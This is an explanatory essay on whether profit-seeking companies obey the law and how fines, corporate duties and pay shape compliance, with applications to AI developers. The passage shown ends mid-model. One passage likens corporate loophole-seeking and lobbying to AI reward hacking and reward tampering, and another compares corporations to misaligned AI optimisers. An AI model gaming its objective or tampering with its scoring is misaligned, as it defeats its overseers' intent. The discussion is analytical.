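# Can profit-driven companies be trusted to obey the law? How legal and collective limits on corporate conduct work, and what this means for AI

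## What are the two positions?

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and it continues to exist when its founders leave. Most large businesses are corporations, including the developers of the most capable AI models. Every industrial country has laws about how corporations may pursue profit, for instance what a factory may put into a river or what a seller of shares must disclose. Economists and lawyers have long argued about whether companies can be trusted to obey those laws, usually as part of a wider dispute over whom a corporation should serve. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, dates that wider dispute at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the *Harvard Law Review*.

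The sceptical position is that companies pursue profit, and comply with the law only when breaking it would cost them more. Complying here means doing what the law requires, whatever the motive. The collective position is that law is how a society acts together to set the terms on which anyone may pursue profit, so the public has to bind companies whether or not it trusts them. Some writers hold both positions, and most of the disagreement is about whether the law succeeds in binding companies.

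### Some terms

Shareholders own a corporation. Their shares usually carry a claim on its profits and a vote for its board of directors, which hires and dismisses the managers who run the business. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much the company owes. This lets a company raise money from millions of strangers who will never read its accounts. It also means that when a company does more damage than it can pay for, someone else bears the rest. Often this is a third party who never bought from the company, worked for it or lent it money, such as a family living downstream of a factory. Unlike a customer, the family can't protect itself by refusing to deal with the company, which is one of the main reasons for having pollution laws.

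A regulator is a public body that applies the rules for an industry or activity and pursues those who break them. Civil penalties require a company to pay money or to stop or repair something. Criminal penalties follow a conviction and include fines for the company and prison for individuals.

Several of these terms appear at the front of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. Each Class A share carries one vote. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The document also includes a notice that the SEC has not approved the shares, and that telling buyers otherwise is a criminal offence.

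### Why a company might obey only when it pays

The sceptical position is an argument about pressure, and it needs no villains. It runs in four steps.

1. Managers answer to investors, who choose the board that can dismiss them.
2. Investors reward profit. They buy shares for the return, and companies pay senior managers partly in shares so that the managers want the same thing.
3. Companies that forgo profit lose ground. Capital moves to rivals with better returns, and those rivals can then cut prices, hire away staff and take customers.
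4. So a company obeys the law only as far as disobedience costs more. To a manager under these pressures a fine is one more expense, to weigh, after allowing for the chance of never having to pay it, against what the violation brings in.

The economist Milton Friedman set out most of the first three steps in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), though in defence of business. He argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and spends their money when he gives up profit for a social cause. Friedman thought the stockholders would dismiss such an executive, and customers and employees would leave for firms with fewer scruples. A sceptic need only add that an executive who turns down a profitable violation faces the same pressures.

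On the second step, *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) adds that boards and executives are supposed to restrain the company, but their stock options reward them for whatever raises its share price. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings on its opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. Purdue eventually faced consequences, but most of the harm had already been done.

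However, the fourth step does not follow from the other three alone. It also requires that investors value illegal profits as much as legal ones and that managers consider only the company's losses. Neither condition obviously holds. A manager who risks prison, for example, also has a personal loss to consider.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some writers on AI governance make a stronger version of the third step for AI developers. They argue that training the most capable models takes more chips and data centres than donations can fund, so the money has to come from large technology companies and investors who could just as well fund a competitor. A developer that might shelve a finished model for altruistic reasons is a worse investment than one that would not, so it must act like a profit-maximiser or lose its computing power and researchers to a company that does.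 This is a selection argument, so the predicted outcome is the same whatever the founders want.

A fair amount of evidence supports the sceptical position. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares three developers with different legal structures. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit and has become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects some of its directors. Lévesque concludes that all three need capital and end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest.

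Anthropic's need for capital is easy to believe given the sums involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. He interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI faster.

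Developers make the argument themselves. Anthropic's earlier safety policies committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The news outlet Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Stan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each called for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed to go public.

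This testimony is somewhat less credible because its argument also serves as an excuse for the conduct it predicts. Anthropic conceded in the same policy that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen.

There is also evidence on the other side. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, in which the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". A prospectus is a sales document, but the company did stay competitive. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion just before its stock market listing.

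Gadinis's explanation is commercial. Anthropic sells mainly to enterprises such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for predictability. Elon Musk's xAI relies on advertisers, who pay for engagement, and sells a chatbot with an "Unhinged" voice mode. So the same capital markets have funded quite different conduct. A defender of the selection argument can answer that caution was Anthropic's way of making money. That may be true, but if any sacrifice can count as a long-term investment, the argument is little help in predicting what a developer will do next year.

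Tangermann expects Anthropic to answer above all to its shareholders once it is public, but outside shareholders can neither outvote the founders nor control the board. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust fills three of the seven board seats, and the other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, fill another three. The trust nominates the last member, subject to the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Investors influence such a company less through their votes than through its need to raise more money from them.

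### Are companies misaligned optimisers?

Some sceptics compare companies with the dangerous AI of thought experiments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, until it has consumed everything else. In a talk reported by Boing Boing (2017), the novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs", machines that optimise for one kind of growth above any moral consideration. O'Reilly uses the same phrase and concludes that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that build and own them.

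Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used the likeness between companies and AI to suggest that the runaway AI Silicon Valley fears is really its own capitalism. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that corporations and superintelligent machines would both be non-human optimisers, indifferent to most of what people value, but rejects Chiang's inference. He points out that the resemblance between fusion plants and stars does not show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Alexander's concession matters more than his objection for the question of corporate lawbreaking, because he too thinks that companies optimise for money while ignoring things their own staff know to be important.

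Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes a more damaging criticism. A corporation consists of people with differing aims, and it operates among governments, rivals and trading partners who think as fast as it does. Much of the pressure to comply also falls on individuals, so a chief executive may pass up a profitable course for fear of personal liability. Even if a company assassinated a rival's boss, to take Arbital's example, the people who ran the legal risk would not collect all of the gain. This is the gap in the sceptic's fourth step, because a legislature that cannot make a company care can still deter its managers by putting them at personal risk.

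### The reply: nobody needs to trust the company

The collective position can start from an equally low opinion of corporate motives. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Schneier (2025) writes that corporations are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with", and argues for more government. He distinguishes two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust rests on what we know of a friend's morals and reputation, while social trust is confidence in the behaviour of strangers, based on laws and security technology. Someone who gets into an Uber doesn't need to know anything about the driver's character, because tracking, ratings and the rules make both of them behave. Schneier considers it a category error to ask whether a company is trustworthy in the way a friend is.

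Law adds rules that apply to every competitor at once. In the sceptic's third step, the scrupulous company loses to the unscrupulous one, but if all companies face the same enforced rule, none loses its place by obeying it. A developer can therefore say that it cannot bind itself and still ask for someone to bind the whole industry. Anthropic did so in its 2026 policy, which recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough.

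Friedman also made a democratic argument for the collective position. An executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the owners' interest requires is in effect levying a tax and choosing how to spend it, without having been elected. Friedman thought such decisions belong to the political process. He did not want a great many rules, and he warned businessmen that their talk of social responsibility would lead to government control. But the division of labour he proposed, in which the public writes the rules and companies make money within them, does not depend on how many rules there are.

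Friedman's formula comes in two versions. Early in the essay, he says executives should earn all they can for the owners while following society's "basic rules", by which he means both law and ethical custom. The better-known version, in the closing line, is much narrower. There he says business must stay "within the rules of the game", which he defines as open and free competition without deception or fraud.

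Both sides use this formula. Supporters of the collective position take it as a plan to let companies pursue profit and put the effort into setting and enforcing the limits. Sceptics object that it gives managers an instruction but no reason to follow it when breaking a rule is profitable. Friedman discussed at length who would punish an executive for generosity, but he didn't say who would punish one for breaking the law.

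*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, restates the formula in machine learning terms. Profit is the corporation's reward, and society intends the corporation to seek it within the law. A company can depart from that intention by breaking a law and accepting the expected loss. It can find a loophole, which resembles reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on a badly specified goal. Or it can try to influence the law itself, which resembles reward tampering, where a system interferes with the scoring. Heavier fines address lawbreaking but not loopholes, and a company with enough influence over the legislature may keep the fines small.

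Schneier grants that governments already have trouble regulating corporations and asks why anyone should expect them to manage AI. He answers that they have to, which is a reason to try but not evidence that they will succeed.

### Want to, do, can be made to

People on both sides tend to treat three questions as one: whether companies want to obey the law, whether they do, and whether anyone can make them.

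Whether a company wants to obey the law, whether it does, and whether anyone could force it to are separate questions. A restaurant owner who would otherwise stack boxes in front of the fire exit may keep it clear because an inspector visits. A company with sincere founders may break a safety rule through carelessness. Another may comply for years out of habit, or because its engineers would otherwise resign, in a country whose regulator could not force it to do anything. Sceptics tend to treat a profit motive as proof that a company breaks the law. Supporters of collective limits tend to assume that because society has the right to bind companies, it is able to do so.

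Much of the public argument about AI developers concerns only the first question. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, expects the real test of Anthropic's mission to come when the public benefit gets expensive. Ann Lipton, a law professor whom Tangermann quotes, thinks the founders and the trust hold the real power, so "you either trust that they are going to balance the interests of society" or you don't. A company's internal arrangements leave outsiders with that choice. By contrast, a buyer can rely on the notice about the SEC in Anthropic's prospectus without judging the founders' character, provided that somebody actually prosecutes people who lie.

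## When does breaking the law pay a company?

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, gave a formula for when breaking the law is worthwhile. It covers offences of every kind, from burglary to tax evasion and traffic violations. Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. This is close to what sceptics say about companies, though it may be a doubtful account of burglars.

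### Becker's rule

Call the company's gain from a violation G, the chance that the authorities catch and sanction it p, and the sanction F. The company collects G either way and pays F only if someone catches it, so on average it comes out ahead by G − p × F. The second term, p × F, is the expected penalty. A company that cares only about money, and doesn't mind risk, breaks the law when

G > p × F

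Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even detection probability, G/F. Above that probability, the violation no longer pays. F must include whatever the company has to give back, as well as any fine.

Suppose a factory saves $2 million a year by dumping its waste in a river instead of paying a contractor to remove it. The waste does $5 million of damage downstream, and inspectors catch one such factory in ten. If the fine equals the damage, the expected penalty is only $500,000, and the factory still gains $1.5 million by dumping. Inspectors would have to catch 40% of such factories ($2 million divided by $5 million) before dumping stopped being profitable.

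For the factory to bear the full harm, H, on average, p × F has to equal H, so the fine has to be H/p. Here that is $50 million, ten times the damage, because inspectors catch only one factory in ten and its fine also has to cover the harm done by the other nine. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who published it in 1789.

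A smaller fine would also have stopped the dumping, since any fine above G/p, or $20 million, makes dumping unprofitable on average. A fine of H/p leaves the decision to the factory but makes it account for the harm. If carting the waste away cost $8 million, a factory facing the $50 million fine would dump, and Becker's analysis counts this as the right result because dumping would save more than the damage it did. Many people would say that the factory had bought permission to break the law. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that a prison sentence is a price in units of time. That is a fair answer about deterrence, but it doesn't help a legislature that wants no company to break the law. Such a legislature has to base the fine on the gain of the company that would profit most from breaking it.

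A company that doesn't mind risk responds only to the product p × F, so a government could save money by employing few inspectors and imposing enormous fines. A $500 million fine with a 1% chance of detection deters as well as a $50 million fine with a 10% chance. Becker thought this was probably one reason eighteenth-century criminal law combined severe punishments with little policing. But he noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that even a well-run state should let some harmful violations go, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it is worth.

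### The minimum wage

G, p and F are usually hard to observe all together for the same offence. Underpaying staff is one of the easier cases, because the gain is roughly the wages withheld and the government keeps records of what it makes violators pay.

Under US federal law, an employer that pays less than the minimum wage owes its workers the difference and may have to pay them the same amount again as liquidated damages. A firm that withholds $1 and owes both amounts when caught pays $2, so its break-even probability of detection is 50%. If the government asks only for the original dollar, the break-even probability is 100%. Even a firm certain to be caught then loses nothing by underpaying, and has in effect had an interest-free loan from its staff.

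Stansbury (2025), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage*, estimated what violators pay in practice. Her data include all 160,992 cases since 2005 in which the US Labor Department found that an employer owed back wages (the working paper, *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK* (2024), describes them more fully). The department demanded an equal amount in damages on top of the back wages in fewer than 1% of cases before 2012, and in a little over 30% by 2022–23. It can impose civil penalties only on repeat or wilful violators, and 91% of cases were first offences. Only 6.5% of cases led to any civil penalty, and 1.4% to one larger than the wages owed.

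Stansbury then added up the average cost of getting caught, per dollar withheld, and took the reciprocal. The average first-time violator in 2015–2023 paid $1 in back wages, 19 cents in liquidated damages and 1.5 cents in civil penalties, or $1.205 in all, and 1 divided by 1.205 is 83%. She did the same calculation for other kinds of violator and for the UK, where the tax authority, HMRC, enforces the minimum wage.

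| Violator | Cost of getting caught, per $1 or £1 withheld | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| US Labor Department, first offence | $1.21 | 83% |
| US Labor Department, repeat offence | $1.93 | 52% |
| US Labor Department, first offence, wilful | $2.09 | 48% |
| US Labor Department, repeat offence, wilful | $2.56 | 39% |
| US private lawsuit | $4.00 | 25% |
| HMRC, average violator | £1.78 | 56% |
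| HMRC, average violator not allowed to correct its own mistake | £2.29 | 44% |

In the published article, the range for typical US firms is 47% to 83% for a Labor Department investigation, and the range for typical UK firms is 44% to 56%. The figure for private lawsuits is the least certain because half of the $4 is legal costs, which Stansbury estimated partly from a sample of 42 court cases. Legal costs are also usually a smaller share of the bill when the underpayment is large.

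The real chance of detection is far lower. Stansbury used random inspections of US fast food restaurants, which found violations in about 40% of them. The department inspected about 0.8% of the top twenty brands' restaurants each year, and 69% of those visits found a violation. So inspectors catch about 0.55% of all restaurants each year, or 1.4% of those breaking the law. Over three years, the longest period for which workers can claim back wages, the chance of being caught is about 4.2%. By Becker's rule, that chance deters only if getting caught costs about $24 for each dollar withheld. In the harshest case Stansbury considered, a wilful repeat offender with an unusually large civil penalty, the cost is about $6.

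These figures leave out cases that workers start themselves. About half of the department's investigations follow a complaint, and employees also file thousands of federal lawsuits a year, so the total chance of detection must be higher than 1.4%. It is still unlikely to be near 50%. Stansbury cites an estimate that the department receives one complaint for every 130 violations of the overtime rules. Many workers don't know their pay is illegal, and others fear losing their jobs if they complain.

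In the UK, HMRC identified 1,456 firms underpaying workers in 2018–19. Stansbury estimates that between 10,960 and 94,490 firms were doing so, which means an underpaying firm had a 1.5% to 13% chance of being caught that year. She thinks the true number of violators was larger, because the estimate comes from a survey of employers, who are unlikely to report deliberate underpayment.

A firm may gain more or less than the assumed $1 for each dollar it withholds. It gains less if better-paid workers work harder or stay longer. But a higher minimum wage usually also raises the pay of workers just above it, and a firm that ignores the minimum saves that money too. If this brings the gain to $1.25, underpaying is profitable for the average first-time violator even when detection is certain, because the firm pays only $1.21 when caught.

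Some evidence suggests that employers do think this way. Stansbury cites studies finding that higher penalties reduced violations in US states. But many employers pay the minimum wage even at these odds, and the formula alone can't explain why.

### Meta's scam advertisements

Stansbury had to infer how firms weigh penalties against gains. The news agency Reuters obtained internal documents in which staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, weighed the two themselves. Reuters' stories won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them.

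Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to a November 2024 document, scam advertisements that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a well-known brand or public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to another document, fines were certain, and penalties were expected to reach up to $1 billion. The November document also states that the leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, and not to vet advertisers more strictly voluntarily.

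Other documents describe the limits on enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the systems suspected fraud but were less certain, Meta charged the advertiser more for its advertisements. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million.

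Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view", that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He denied that the company's policy was to act only when forced. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make scammers less competitive in advertising auctions, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

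The $3.5 billion is revenue, while G is the extra profit from running the advertisements. If Meta had blocked them, it would have sold much of the same space to the next-highest bidder, so it would have lost only the difference in price, plus whatever it lost by blocking honest advertisers by mistake. Scams may also drive users away in the long run. G is therefore smaller than $3.5 billion, perhaps much smaller. Using the full $3.5 billion as G in Becker's rule, with F at $1 billion, would give a break-even probability of 350%, which would wrongly imply that even certain detection could not deter Meta.

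A single settlement usually covers several years of conduct, and three years at $7 billion a year is $21 billion of revenue. A $1 billion penalty would exceed the gain only if Meta's extra profit was less than about five cents on each dollar of that revenue. The documents show most clearly that staff were comparing the revenue with the penalty, as sceptics say companies generally do.

The advertisers were committing fraud, but the courts must decide whether Meta itself broke the law by running their advertisements. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that the company knowingly profits from scams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). The US Virgin Islands had brought a similar case in December 2025, and Meta rejects the allegations in that case.

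In Taiwan, F was large enough to make Meta comply. Meta's staff estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (almost $8 billion on 2024 figures). Meta decided to do it only where the law required. Taiwan then required it, with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta rushed to comply. Over 2025 Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations, and the government reported that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96%.

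However, some of the harm moved to other countries. Meta found in its own tests that its systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to people there, which recovered much of the lost revenue. A company that operates in many countries may be able to obey one country's law at little cost by shifting the prohibited conduct to another.

Companies can also badly misjudge F. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 51 attorneys general that it had designed its products to keep children hooked and had misled the public about their safety. According to the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the deal needs a court's approval and would also put an independent auditor inside the company. The settlement doesn't concern scam advertisements, but it is much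 larger than any penalty discussed in the scam documents. Meta's 2024 settlement with Texas over biometric data was $1.4 billion (Fortune, 2026). But spread evenly over ten years, the full $17 billion would be $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this limit weakens the incentive to be careful. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof.

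Suppose a company could spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 million to society (0.1% of $100 billion), far more than it costs. But if the company has only $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to it (0.1% of $10 billion), and it has no financial reason to buy it. The company would need assets of at least $30 billion before the precaution was worth buying, and raising the damages above $100 billion would make no difference.

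The same limit undermines the formula for fines. If the harm is $50 million and the chance of detection is 1%, the formula H/p gives a fine of $5 billion, which would bankrupt most companies, though a $50 million fine would not. Deterring these companies requires a higher chance of detection or a punishment other than money.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe if the company is liable only when it was careless. Say the precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. If the company has to pay for any disaster it causes, even when it was careful, the precaution saves it $10 million on average, as before. If a careful company owes nothing, the precaution saves it the whole expected loss, which is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million. That is more than the $30 million cost, so the company takes the precaution. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows what proper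 care would have been, which is hard to determine in a new industry.

He also examined the other remedies, each of which has a drawback. The law can require liability insurance, which makes the company pay for the expected harm through its premiums. This works well if insurers can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, insurance may make the company less careful, because with full cover even its own assets are no longer at risk. Requiring a minimum level of assets shuts out some companies that would have been careful. Direct safety rules don't depend on the company's wealth, but the regulator has to know which rules to write.

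Whether the largest AI developers could pay for a disaster depends on its size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether they could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly what insurers could cover. Anthropic had enough money to pay that when it filed to sell shares, although its commitments to buy computing power were several times larger than its funds. Its own money would not cover the much larger catastrophes that some developers warn about. Small companies would be unable to pay for smaller disasters. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points to start-ups that sell low-cost automated legal help to thousands of users. If the same error affected every user, these companies could not pay for even a fraction of the damage.

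### What the sums leave out

In these examples, F is the money a company pays to a government or to its victims. Breaking the law can cost the company more than that, and in principle F should include the other costs if anyone can estimate them.

Stansbury deliberately left reputational damage out of her estimates. The UK government publishes the names of firms that underpay, and this may hurt a company with a valuable brand more than the fine does. It does little to a cleaning contractor the public has never heard of. She also points out that relying on reputation to enforce the law puts firms with a reputation to protect at a disadvantage against those without one.

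Losing a licence, or access to a market, can cost a company all its future profits from that business. The US Labor Department can block the sale of goods made by underpaid workers, and such an embargo can cost many times as much as any fine. The department used this power in 43% of garment industry cases but in only 0.15% of cases in all other industries, so few employers in those industries have reason to worry about it. Regulators may hesitate to withdraw a licence because doing so also hurts the company's customers and staff.

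Prison differs from a corporate fine because the manager bears the punishment. Becker converted a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on his freedom, which makes prison a heavy punishment for a well-paid executive. The threat of prison still works when the company is bankrupt, which is why Shavell lists it among the remedies for judgment-proof companies. A company can pay a manager's fine, or compensate him for it through his pay contract, but it can't serve his sentence. The deterrent effect still depends on p, the probability of punishment. Between 1994 and 2020, US courts convicted 38 defendants of federal minimum wage and overtime offences and sent none of them to prison.

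## What do a company's legal duties and pay rules tell its managers to do?

Becker's rule treats a company as a single decision-maker that collects the gain from a violation and pays the fine. In practice, managers make the decision, while shareholders receive most of the gain and bear most of the fine. Corporate law defines managers' duties to the company, and their pay contracts reward them for raising its profits. When breaking the law is profitable, their pay encourages a violation that their duties forbid.

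### The duty to obey the law

Directors and senior managers of an American corporation owe it fiduciary duties, meaning they must act carefully and in its interest, not their own. The details depend on the state that issued the company's charter, wherever the company does business. About half of all listed American companies have chosen Delaware, so its courts largely set the standard. Under the business judgment rule, these courts presume that directors made ordinary business decisions in good faith, and do not hold them liable just because a merger lost money.

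That protection ends where a director knowingly breaks the law. Moon's *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) cites a 2004 ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, that directors may not run a company illegally even if they believe it will profit. Actual profit is no defence either. A company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for knowingly violating the law. If the factory that dumps its waste in the river belonged to a Delaware company, directors who knowingly approved the dumping would breach their duty to the company, even though the dumping made it richer.

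So the law forbids managers to weigh the fine against the gain, as the sceptic pictures them doing. But the people who can enforce this duty are mainly shareholders, who sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, point out that shareholders have little reason to sue over misconduct that made them money. Lawyers partly make up for this, because the hope of a share of a settlement gives them their own reason to pursue a case.

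Directors seldom order crimes. More often they don't know about them, and a rule against knowing violations would give them a reason not to ask. Delaware law addresses this with a duty of oversight, which comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. According to an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting violations, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

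William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Two suits against Boeing's directors show when such a claim can proceed. The first followed two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, and these shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages before they sued. The court let the case proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

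Shareholders brought the second suit after a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, alleging that directors had ignored dozens of red flags. The board had created an aerospace safety committee before the blowout, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton noted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the court dismissed the suit in August 2026 because the board had robust reporting systems and had used its judgment about the risks they revealed. The duty requires a good-faith effort, so directors can satisfy it even while the company keeps having accidents or breaking safety rules.

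Even a strong oversight claim can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Another company then bought Massey. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court later found the oversight claim viable but dismissed it because the plaintiffs no longer owned Massey shares.

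More claims have gone forward recently. In January 2026 the court allowed one over sexual misconduct to proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports. In early 2026, thirty years after *Caremark*, an oversight claim reached trial for the first time. It concerned a listeria outbreak that killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream. When the trial closed, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the judge.

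Directors who settle rarely pay anything themselves. Moon writes that most insurance for directors does not cover breaches of these duties, yet insurers paid the whole of the first Boeing settlement. Admati and colleagues explain that insurers can still pay because the exclusion for knowing violations takes effect only after a final court judgment, which a settlement avoids. Directors therefore risk mainly their reputations and their time.

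### Can a company choose a weaker duty?

The best-known argument against the duty to obey the law is in a footnote to Easterbrook and Fischel's *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982). They were criticising managers who sue to block a takeover, and argued that managers should not pursue their own idea of the public interest at investors' expense. In the footnote, which Moon quotes, they wrote that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules" when it is profitable. They meant regulatory rules, not laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. They reasoned that the penalty for breaking a regulatory rule shows how much the legislature wants companies to sacrifice to obey it, so a company that breaks the rule and pays the penalty has done nothing the legislature minds. This turns Becker's idea that a punishment is a price into advice for managers.

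The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry weight with judges, rejects the idea that a company can buy the right to break the law. That idea also assumes that legislatures set penalties with the harm in mind. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire that its badly maintained equipment had started. It paid the maximum fine, $3.4 million, or about $40,000 for each death. It is hard to believe that California's legislators meant this as the price of a life. A company also pays only if it is caught, so managers who act on this idea have a reason to hide what they are doing.

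Moon argues that some states and countries now offer companies something close to what Easterbrook and Fischel wanted. A company can change its state of incorporation without moving its offices, and states compete for the fees. In Nevada, directors are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, and a claimant must show that the directors knew the conduct was wrongful. A board that never set up a reporting system would escape liability. The Cayman Islands have no such oversight duty either. Shareholders in a private Nevada company generally need to own 15% of it to inspect its records, and a listed company can refuse inspection altogether. Twitter moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada in 2023, when it became X, and Elon Musk's brain implant company Neuralink followed in 2024.

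Moon relies on statutes and cases, and does not show that companies in Nevada break the law more often. Federal and state regulators can fine a Nevada company as easily as a Delaware one. Since claims in Delaware rarely succeed, a company that leaves also escapes less than the difference in the rules suggests. The competition may matter more for its effect on Delaware. Before the Blue Bell trial, a corporate lawyer told Bloomberg Law (*Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, 2026) that a ruling friendly to boards could help the state compete with Nevada and Texas, while one friendly to shareholders could hurt it.

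Moon suggests that prosecutors treat incorporation in a lax jurisdiction as a sign of a weak compliance culture. He doesn't want directors punished for every violation, because that would make them too cautious. He also accepts that some lawbreaking has led to useful reform, as when Uber defied restrictive taxi rules.

### What pay rewards

Managers are seldom taken to court over their duty to obey the law, but their pay gives them a constant incentive to make a profit. Casoni, in *As Long As You Make Money* (2026), uses the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud in 2001. Enron's employees ranked one another, and the company fired those at the bottom and gave lavish bonuses to those at the top. One employee, Louise Kitchen, launched an online trading business with money meant for other purposes, although the chief executive, Jeff Skilling, had repeatedly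 forbidden it. When the business made money, Skilling praised her. A vice-president concluded that even if employees lied and cheated, "as long as you make money, it's all right".

Casoni divides employees into white hats, who never break the law, black hats, who always will, and grey hats, who do it under pressure. Pay matters most for the grey hats. Enron's employees did not all react the same way. Sherron Watkins, for example, warned the chairman about the accounts. Casoni chose his cases because they ended in scandal, so they can't show how often strong pay incentives lead to crime. Enron's fraud ruined its shareholders, who would have wanted to stop it had they known. Misconduct that makes shareholders richer is a harder problem, because better supervision on their behalf won't prevent it.

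### How a pay rise can weaken a fine

Admati and colleagues built a model of this harder case. A company divides its resources between a beneficial activity, x_b, and a harmful one, x_h, which together cannot exceed 1. In their main example,

profit = 4√x_b + 3√x_h − fine

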